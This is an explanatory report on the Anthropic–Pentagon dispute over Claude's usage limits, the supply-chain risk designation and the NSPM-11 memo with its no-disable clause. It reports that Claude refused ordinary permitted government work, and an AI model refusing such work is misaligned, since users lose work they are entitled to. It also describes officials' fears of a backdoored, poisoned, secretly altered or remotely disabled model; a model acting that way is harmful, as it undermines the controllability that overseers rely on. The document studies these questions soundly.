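# NSPM-11 and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

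## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, 2026, directs US military and intelligence agencies to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The memo does not name any company. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that, according to AI and legal experts, the memo was shaped by a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, over what the military may do with the company's model, Claude.

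US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contract terms that ruled out certain uses. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all of those limits. The company agreed to drop most of them and kept two, a ban on lethal autonomous warfare and a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. By March 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to national security and ordered Claude off its systems. (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and the court papers follow it.)

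Much of the chronology is settled. After Anthropic sued, a judge in the Northern District of California set out the uncontested facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated August 27. The judge ruled mostly for Anthropic, but a month later a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case, so the legal conclusions are much less secure than the facts.

### Claude inside the government

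Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, analyze documents and write code. With access to other software, it can also act as an agent, carrying out a task without a person directing each step. Like all such models, it makes mistakes and sometimes behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, and runs separate safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Anthropic also holds customers to a usage policy, the contract terms that list what they may not do with Claude.

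Claude Gov is a set of Claude versions that Anthropic built for national security customers. The Pentagon began using them in March 2025 through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic trained them to work with classified material, which ordinary Claude may refuse to handle. They also lack safeguards that intervene. A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot affect the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping a written promise, because Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or directly see what the military was doing with the model.

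The Pentagon also agreed to looser terms than ordinary customers do. As of January 2026, its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* described much broader prohibitions that February, including one on battlefield management, but those seem to come from the general policy. The two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start.

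Nobody at the Pentagon seems to have minded the two restrictions at first. While they were in place, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, approved Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified data. In July the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI got contracts of the same size. But Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings until early 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*.

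Government lawyers later found one complaint to cite. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this, and the judge in California saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, took such refusals more seriously. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority cited "more than one occasion" on which restrictions inside Claude had stopped work that government users wanted done.

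### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's negotiator was Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering and chief technology officer. He took over the military's AI portfolio in August 2025 and began scrutinizing Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. Michael said the argument over autonomous weapons followed a debate about how the military could use AI in Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense program, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

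According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), formal talks began in September 2025 over whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The platform launched on December 9 with Google's Gemini, and staff could use it for jobs such as writing documents and doing research, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to replace every usage restriction with a new term allowing the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses".

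Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. The judge found that the private negotiations were consistently respectful. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each restriction he kept, and his argument on surveillance was about gaps in the law. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a powerful model can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale. So some of what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance is legal now,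 and a contract allowing all lawful uses would permit it. Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Amodei objected to using current models in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, because he believed the models make too many errors and that an error could kill American troops or civilians. He did not oppose such weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and called the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, and wrote that it had not accepted.

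On its face, the weapons ban looks temporary, because better models and proper oversight would remove most of the case for it. The surveillance ban would make sense until Congress changed the law. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up these limits would erode the purpose its founders created it to serve, and no engineering would remove that reason.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael replied that suppliers should not be making these rules. He told reporters in February 2026 that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the military complies. He argued that a company that adds its own limits is making policy for the armed forces without a democratic mandate, and that surveillance law had already been through that process of legislation and regulation. On autonomy, he pointed to regulations that the Pentagon had written over many years, which have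 to address questions such as what a base may do about a drone swarm that arrives faster than people can react. He accepted the need for guardrails, but wanted them "tuned for military applications".

This argument is strong, because elected officials answer for what the military does, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will be available for it. Michael's favorite example also shows how hard it is to write a limit on autonomous weapons into a contract. On a podcast in March, he asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Such a laser fits Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, because it picks and attacks targets without a human. But it destroys machines, so it is unclear whether a ban on *lethal* autonomous warfare would cover it, and somebody would have to decide.

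The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic asked for a role in approving military operations. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role, and the judge found no evidence that it wanted any limit beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be roughly right, since allowing exceptions is more lenient than a flat ban, but an officer who has to call the company for one is still asking its permission.

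Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell tried to play down the dispute over specific uses. In a post that the Associated Press quoted in Newsday, he wrote that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the parties differed little in practice, and the remaining dispute was mostly over who decides which uses are allowed. Parnell's remark that such surveillance is illegal does not address Amodei's complaint that buying and combining personal data at scale can be lawful, so I give it less weight.

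### The January strategy memo

While Michael and Amodei were still trading drafts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general rule in a six-page AI strategy memo, which the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and listed seven projects to get there. One was GenAI.mil, meant to give three million personnel access to leading models at all classification levels. Another would build AI agents for battle management, including "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. He also wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release.

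One sentence in the strategy runs directly against Amodei's argument about reliability. The Pentagon must accept, Hegseth wrote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the work of getting a model to do reliably what people intend.)

Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered his acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. After that order, Michael could hardly let Anthropic keep its two restrictions without making an exception to a department-wide policy.

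Hegseth was blunter in public, dismissing AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" in a January speech at SpaceX, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He also announced there that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil. OpenAI joined in early February, and by late that month Anthropic was the only one of the four contract holders that had not.

### The question about a military operation

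In early January US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through its contract with Palantir, a defense software company, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*. Accounts of Anthropic's reaction differ considerably.

According to Michael's account on a podcast in March, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved its AI, and both Palantir and the Pentagon took the question as a hint that they might lose access. This raised the concern that the software might refuse to work in the next fight. Michael said he took this to Hegseth, and that the Pentagon's leaders then realized how much they depended on one supplier with no alternative ready. Ma noted that Anthropic has called the inquiry routine.

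Freedberg made a stronger claim in June, writing that Anthropic had raised questions in February about reports that the military was using Claude to plan attacks on Venezuela and Iran. Freedberg's sentence links to Amodei's February 26 statement, in which Amodei mentioned neither country and wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

The court record is less detailed than either story. Michael stated in a declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor that supports military operations. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Both sides accept that, before the government took any action against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon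 that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority nevertheless described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation, and said the dispute left the Pentagon unsure the model would perform as needed.

Someone at Anthropic probably asked a question that the Pentagon took as a threat. The evidence that anyone at Anthropic objected is weak. Michael's alarm may still have been sincere, since Claude had no substitute on classified networks at the time. But the episode cannot have started the dispute, because the Pentagon had demanded the "all lawful uses" term months before the raid.

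### The ultimatum and the refusal

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her description of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

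Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

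Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential. They are slightly less contradictory than they look, because Michael feared dependence, and a product can be dangerous to rely on precisely because nothing can replace it. The remedies still conflict, since an official who truly expected Anthropic to sabotage its model would have little reason to force the company to keep supplying it.

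Anthropic said new contract language from the Pentagon "made virtually no progress" on either restriction. On February 26, Parnell called the Pentagon's request simple and "common-sense" and said no company would dictate terms for operational decisions (Salcedo, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, 2026). Amodei refused the same day, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He added that it was the Pentagon's prerogative to choose other contractors and that Anthropic would make any handover smooth. Michael responded on X by accusing Amodei of lying and of having a "God-complex" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

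### The February 27 posts and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but that the Pentagon and similar agencies would get six months to phase Claude out. He accused a "radical left, woke company" of trying to dictate how the military fights and make it obey terms of service instead of the Constitution. He threatened to use the full power of the presidency against Anthropic, with civil and criminal consequences, if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

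Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over the military's operational decisions, and directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also forbade every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from doing any business with Anthropic. That order would have applied to Amazon and Google, which both sell to the Pentagon and each own at least a tenth of Anthropic. Hegseth still required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

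The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models that day, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies followed within days. Meanwhile, Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic. On March 2 he approved a four-page risk assessment calling the company an unacceptable threat. On the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, dated March 3, confirming the designation.

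A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, the computer systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. It lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier from contracts and subcontracts for those systems. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and so left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

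Government lawyers described that boundary differently in two court cases. They told the D.C. Circuit that contractors may not use Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts. In the California case, they conceded that a contractor could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *ICYMI*. The Pentagon had issued two designations under different statutes, which may explain some of the difference.

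On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every component to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by about the start of September, and to add the prohibition to current and future contracts. (Anthropic dates this order to March 6.) The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

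## What NSPM-11 says and the evidence that it responds to the dispute

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is a six-page set of orders from Trump to 15 senior officials, including the defense secretary, the attorney general and the directors of national intelligence, the CIA and the FBI. Trump signed it three months after Anthropic sued, while both cases were still open. Most of the memo is about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster, but two passages put conditions on suppliers. The no-disable clause bars any company from being able to shut off or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. The termination provision orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. Observers who connect the memo to Anthropic are mostly thinking of these two passages.

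### What a presidential memorandum can do

A national security presidential memorandum is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can tell officials how to use powers they already have, such as choosing suppliers and negotiating contract terms. It cannot change a statute, spend money that Congress has not approved or impose duties directly on a private company. Section 7 of NSPM-11 requires agencies to carry out Trump's orders within the law and their budgets. Under the same section, the memo creates no rights that a person or company could enforce in court. A company that loses a contract therefore cannot sue merely because an agency misapplied the memo, though it could still sue under the contract, a statute or the Constitution. A later president can cancel NSPM-11, just as Trump cancelled the Biden memo it replaced.

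So the memo reaches companies through their contracts. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specializes in procurement law, told Freedberg that the administration would have to put the policy into effect contract by contract. She said the administration clearly wanted an easier way to get rid of contractors and subcontractors, and that she was waiting to see "what that looks like in a clause". *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), which the law firm Crowell wrote for its clients, says the memo's main policies will likely become contract requirements.

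### The four pillars and the deadlines

Trump grouped those policies under four "pillars". Under the adoption pillar, agencies must look for missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the newest commercial models "without delay". Under the adaptation pillar, they should start from commercial or open-source products, from both large and small suppliers. They may customize a system or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial one.

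The assurance pillar contains the no-disable clause and requires rigorous testing of systems. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor and correct a system, and steerable means that they can shape its internal behavior toward a given set of objectives. A model that refuses lawful requests because of its training, as ordinary Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, might fail that standard.

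The last pillar, accountability, covers the government's own conduct. Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

The memo also gave officials 11 tasks with dates attached, four of them due within 90 days and seven within 120.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Officials responsible |
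|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons | Hegseth |
| September 3 | Write a policy governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
| September 3 | Issue a classified annex | Not specified |
| September 3 | Plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director |
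| October 3 | Change purchasing so that new models from multiple vendors arrive faster | Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| October 3 | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models | Pentagon, Energy Department and intelligence agencies |
| October 3 | Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | Pentagon, Energy Department and intelligence agencies |
| October 3 | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Federal personnel director |
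| October 3 | Create an AI training curriculum | Pentagon and the director of national intelligence |
| October 3 | Draft a strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| October 3 | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Pentagon and intelligence agencies |

Only the purchasing task directly concerns how agencies choose suppliers. Companies also take part in the partnerships, but they join voluntarily and get help with security. The no-disable clause and the termination provision have no dates, so an agency could apply them immediately or wait months.

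The memo makes no exception for any named company, model or agency. An agency head may waive the termination provision for at most a year, but Trump did not specify who should get a waiver. Some accounts wrongly report an exception for a specific agency. Tech Jack Solutions' *The Defense AI Vendor Hierarchy After NSPM-11* describes a "narrow carve-out" letting the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cybersecurity, keep using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking and code-checking abilities that was announced in April 2026. The mistake probably came from a loose sentence in Freedberg's article, which mentioned the NSA's use of Mythos and the waiver together. The memo mentions the NSA only to assign tasks to its director.

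### Traces of the dispute in the text

Trump opened the memo by blaming "previous administrations" for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Given Claude's monopoly in classified settings, he most likely meant Anthropic. The blame is partly misplaced because, although agencies started using Claude under Biden, the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov and signed its own agreement with Anthropic under Trump.

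He also promised troops and intelligence officers "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most", and a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". Losing the tools during a conflict is close to what Michael said he feared after the Venezuela raid.

A third sign of the dispute is the promise to safeguard "the constitutional chain of command", a calmer version of Trump's February complaint that Anthropic was putting its terms of service above the Constitution. The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026), a Bloomberg story, interprets the phrase as acknowledging both sides' concerns, because Anthropic also feared unconstitutional uses of AI. That reading seems generous to the drafters, although they did define the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective". The phrase is better evidence of motive than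 of a new rule for companies. Trump used it in his statement of purpose and used a shorter version in his order to rewrite Directive 3000.09, but it does not appear in section 2, the part of the memo that the termination provision enforces.

NSPM-11's omissions suggest otherwise. As The Star noted, Trump did not require agencies to adopt the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic had refused, and did not order them to designate offending companies as supply-chain risks. If he had simply wanted to make the Pentagon's position national policy, that term was the obvious one to include. Leaving it out changed little at the Pentagon, where Hegseth's January strategy already required it, but the intelligence agencies received no such order.

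### What the White House said about its reasons

The administration's public explanations never mention Anthropic. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) blames Biden's memo for single-vendor dependencies that "left our warfighters exposed". Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote on social media that the new memo would bring in multiple vendors "to prevent single points of failure" and ensure that nobody could disable a system without approval. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US says it will speed development and use of AI for national security*, quoted the post.

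Officials said more while the policy was still in draft, but only anonymously, and they disagreed with one another. On March 9, the day Anthropic sued, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing an executive order to remove Anthropic from the government. According to the story, there was little precedent for a president cutting ties with a named American company in this way. It is unclear whether the memo includes any of that order.

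By late April the mood had changed, largely because agencies wanted Mythos. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), dated April 29, described a draft executive action that could help the administration calm the dispute. One source called the effort a way to "save face and bring em back in". The next day Bloomberg published more detail in a story that ThePrint ran as *White House AI memo hits issues driving Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). Its sources emphasized that the draft was months old, would replace Biden's memo and was not specific to Anthropic, but some officials thought the draft could give the Pentagon political cover to back down quietly.

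A senior White House official denied that the memo was a way to reconcile with Anthropic. The official told Bloomberg that the administration wanted other vendors in place quickly, so that the military would have the technology it needed "when" Anthropic's products were gone. This may be the best direct evidence that the dispute shaped the memo, because the official described the push for more vendors as preparation for losing Anthropic. However, the evidence comes from one unnamed person talking about a draft.

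If Bloomberg's sources described the draft accurately, the last five weeks of editing seem to have favored the Pentagon over Anthropic. The sources said the draft would have required defense and intelligence agencies to assure vendors in contracts that the government would not use their AI for unauthorized surveillance. The signed memo forbids such surveillance but does not require agencies to put that assurance in contracts. It does suggest contract clauses as a way to enforce the no-disable rule against companies.

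### How outside experts read it

Freedberg's June 8 article has the most emphatic judgments. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and its early AI program, Project Maven, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that the memo came from the dispute. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, said more narrowly that the passages on working with companies clearly reflect the dispute, which leaves open the possibility that the rest of the memo had other origins.

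Tillipman emphasized something else. She did not claim to know the drafters' intent, but she thought the memo was less about Anthropic's lawsuits than about a continuing problem, the government's dependence on single suppliers. In her view the administration had looked at what went wrong and was preparing for the next fight, whoever it might be with. (She and Shanahan also disagree about whether the memo could help the government in court.)

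Tillipman's reading is compatible with Shanahan's. The Pentagon's dependence on one supplier made a disagreement over contract terms feel like an emergency, so reducing that dependence also responds to the dispute. But her account explains more of the text. A memo aimed only at punishing Anthropic would not need new purchasing procedures, and the Pentagon had already designated the company and cancelled its agreement. Nguyen and Horowitz give some support to both views in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memo's purpose is to manage the government's dependence on technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He adds that the no-disable clause "cannot be read apart from" the standoff with Anthropic.

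None of these people seems to have helped draft NSPM-11, so their agreement shows that the connection is easy to see in the text but adds little evidence beyond the text itself.

### What the dispute does not explain

Much of the memo would make sense even if Anthropic had accepted all of the Pentagon's terms. Agencies would still need secure data centers, trained staff and common ways to test AI. The memo also requires the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, and the Energy Department to develop national security uses of AI through its Genesis Mission. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) didn't mention the contract dispute. It attributed the memo to a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting AI too slowly, and gave much of its space to theft. One concern was distillation,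 in which a developer repeatedly queries someone else's model and uses the answers to build an imitation. In April the White House had accused China of doing this to American models on an industrial scale.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) lists the dispute as one of several causes. Klare thinks US officials want to prevent further "corporate overreach", but also cites the hacking abilities of Mythos and AI models that got around their makers' guardrails. He treats the memo as a companion to a June 2 executive order, which asks developers to submit powerful models for government review before release. Those other causes fit the executive order better than the memo, which has no process for reviewing models before release.

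Even the order to update Directive 3000.09, which covers one of the two subjects Anthropic cared about, is weak evidence that NSPM-11 responds to the dispute. Horowitz told Freedberg that the Pentagon had already announced an update, and that updating the directive made sense because the technology had changed.

### Comparison with Biden's memorandum

Trump would probably have replaced Biden's policy, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), even without the dispute. The Biden White House set out that policy in its *National Security Memorandum on AI* in October 2024. Comparing NSPM-11 with NSM-25 helps to separate what Trump added from what he inherited.

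Opinions differ widely on how much NSPM-11 changes. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" once the rhetoric is set aside. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, dismisses the memo's language on rights as "lip service".

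Horowitz is right about purchasing. In NSM-25, Biden ordered the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to set up a working group, which had 210 days to recommend ways to buy AI faster, help inexperienced companies compete and give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems". The text therefore doesn't support the Fact Sheet's charge that NSM-25 fostered dependence on one vendor. The recommendations were due in May 2025, four months into Trump's term, so his administration was at least partly responsible for any failure to follow through. Trump's version is more direct because it requires agencies to change their purchasing procedures within 120 days instead of waiting for recommendations.

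NSPM-11 drops the public safety testing set up under Biden, who made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main government contact for companies willing to have their models tested for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Trump's memo gives Commerce no role, though the June 2 executive order now partly covers this testing, with the NSA deciding which models qualify. Nguyen concludes that the new approach brings testing in-house, but under NSM-25 the agency that wanted to use a model, not the institute, was already responsible for deciding whether it was fit for national security use, and it still is.

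The two documents differ most on rights. Biden repeatedly paired the use of AI with protections for human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety, and made international rules for AI one of his three objectives. Trump kept civil liberties, privacy and the Constitution and dropped the rest of that language. Biden also told defense and intelligence agencies to review how they handle models trained on personal information about Americans, including information sold commercially. NSPM-11 has no equivalent to this review, which covered an issue close to the gap in the law that worried Amodei. Trump rescinded the guidance associated with NSM-25 and ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems to replace it. Horowitz's claim of continuity depends heavily on how much of the old guidance officials put into the new policy.

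The purchasing section of NSM-25 has no equivalent of the no-disable clause or the termination provision. Biden's officials worried about companies that could not enter the market and models that might be unsafe, but not about a supplier withdrawing its product or limiting its use. That concern entered the policy between October 2024 and June 2026, and the dispute with Anthropic is by far the most likely reason.

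## The rule that no supplier may disable or alter a deployed system

The no-disable clause is one sentence in section 2(c) of the memo. In the text published by the White House, it orders agencies to make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that Americans rely on for their missions, to disable or degrade it, or to change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. In Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen sums this up as a ban on "kill switches". The sentence is fairly clear as a ban on kill switches, but much less clear about the kind of limit that Anthropic actually placed on the Pentagon.

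### The wording, phrase by phrase

Trump addressed the order to agencies, not companies. The "national security enterprise" that must carry it out includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, any other agency that uses national security systems, and agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role". That last category could include parts of many civilian departments. Companies are bound only through their contracts, although an agency can also hold their conduct against them under the termination provision.

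The memo does not define "commercial entity", but the term presumably includes the company that trained a model, the cloud provider that runs it and the contractor that built it into a larger product. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through partner companies, so an agency might have to check several firms for a single system. The government is exempt from the rule, and agencies need to be able to stop a system because the same section requires AI to be controllable.

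Under the phrase "possesses the capability", a supplier fails the test if it could shut the system off, whatever its motives or past behavior. Taken literally, the test is hard to meet by contract, because forbidding a company to shut the system off doesn't remove its ability to do so. Yet the memo lets agencies comply "through contractual clauses or other means". If the drafters thought a contract clause could be enough, they may have used "capability" loosely, to include what a company is legally free to do as well as what it is technically able to do.

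The four forbidden acts overlap. A supplier could prevent use by blocking accounts, without touching the software. Disabling stops the system itself, and degrading makes it slower, less accurate or less useful. The word "materially" allows small changes, but the memo sets no threshold. Most real updates fall between correcting a typo in a menu, which would not count as a material change, and replacing one model with another, which surely would.

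The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follow "materially modify" with no comma, so grammatically they most naturally apply only to modifying. On that reading, an agency could approve a supplier's change to a model, but would have to make sure that no supplier could disable one, even with permission. Most readers have taken the words to cover disabling too. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval. Nguyen reads the rule the same way, and so did Kratsios, the White House science director, in his post about the memo.

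Their reading is probably the intended one, and it works better in practice. A cloud company that runs a system for an agency has to be able to take it offline for maintenance, which the strict reading would rule out. On either reading, the supplier must tell the government about a change and get approval for it. The memo does not name the official who can give that approval.

The clause protects only systems that people "depend on for their missions". It may not cover a trial that nobody relies on or a model that the supplier has not yet delivered.

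Crowell told its clients that agencies must use contract clauses to comply, but the phrase "or other means" gives them a choice. An agency could run a model on its own computers and keep a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could also choose an open-source model, which anyone can download and run. Having a second supplier ready would make the agency less dependent on the original supplier, though it would not reduce that supplier's power.

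### Michael's assessment of the risk

The best evidence of what officials feared is Michael's March 2 risk assessment, the only analysis behind the supply-chain risk designation that Anthropic challenged in California. His main concern was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior, with disastrous results, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines.

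He also warned of drift, in which a model's performance changes over time, and claimed that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Nobody can fully inspect how a large language model reaches its answers, so Michael thought the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which are concealed ways to access a system or change what it does. A new version might also include changes that the Pentagon had not approved and could not easily detect.

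Michael based his judgment that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat on the company's behavior as well as its technology. By his account, the risk was potentially manageable at first but grew as Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, asked for an approval role in operations, became hostile in the press and questioned a military operation. His assessment therefore covers what Anthropic might want to do as well as what it could do, while the no-disable clause deals only with what a supplier could do.

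Michael wrote about Anthropic disabling Claude, altering its behavior and causing it to degrade, and the clause similarly lists disabling, degrading and modifying. The overlap suggests that the drafters had the Pentagon's arguments in mind, although anyone writing about the subject might choose those words.

Michael's account changed once the case was in court. In a declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, told a March hearing that the worry was that Anthropic "will manipulate the software" so that it did not work as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Government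 lawyers eventually wrote that the danger was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it. They said real-time access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

On May 19, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) still summarized the Pentagon's position as a concern that the company might shut off its system at any time. Trump signed the memo 17 days later. The memo's ban on disabling a system corresponds to this concern, which Michael had dropped from his second declaration. Its ban on unapproved modification corresponds to the fear that government lawyers kept.

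### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Anthropic responded with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The government did not dispute their description of the technology, and the judge in the Northern District of California accepted it.

Anthropic provides a model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and its role in deployment ends there. The deployed model is static, so it does not change or get worse on its own. Anthropic cannot get into it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see the prompts that military users type. Michael's claim about drift was therefore wrong in the form he gave it, because Anthropic has no way to introduce new data into a model that is already in use. (A static model can still become less useful as the world changes around it, but that happens with any supplier.)

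Anthropic also cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model to replace the old one. Before anyone uses the new model for real work, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate its behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise this testing and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The Pentagon decides when a new version goes into service.

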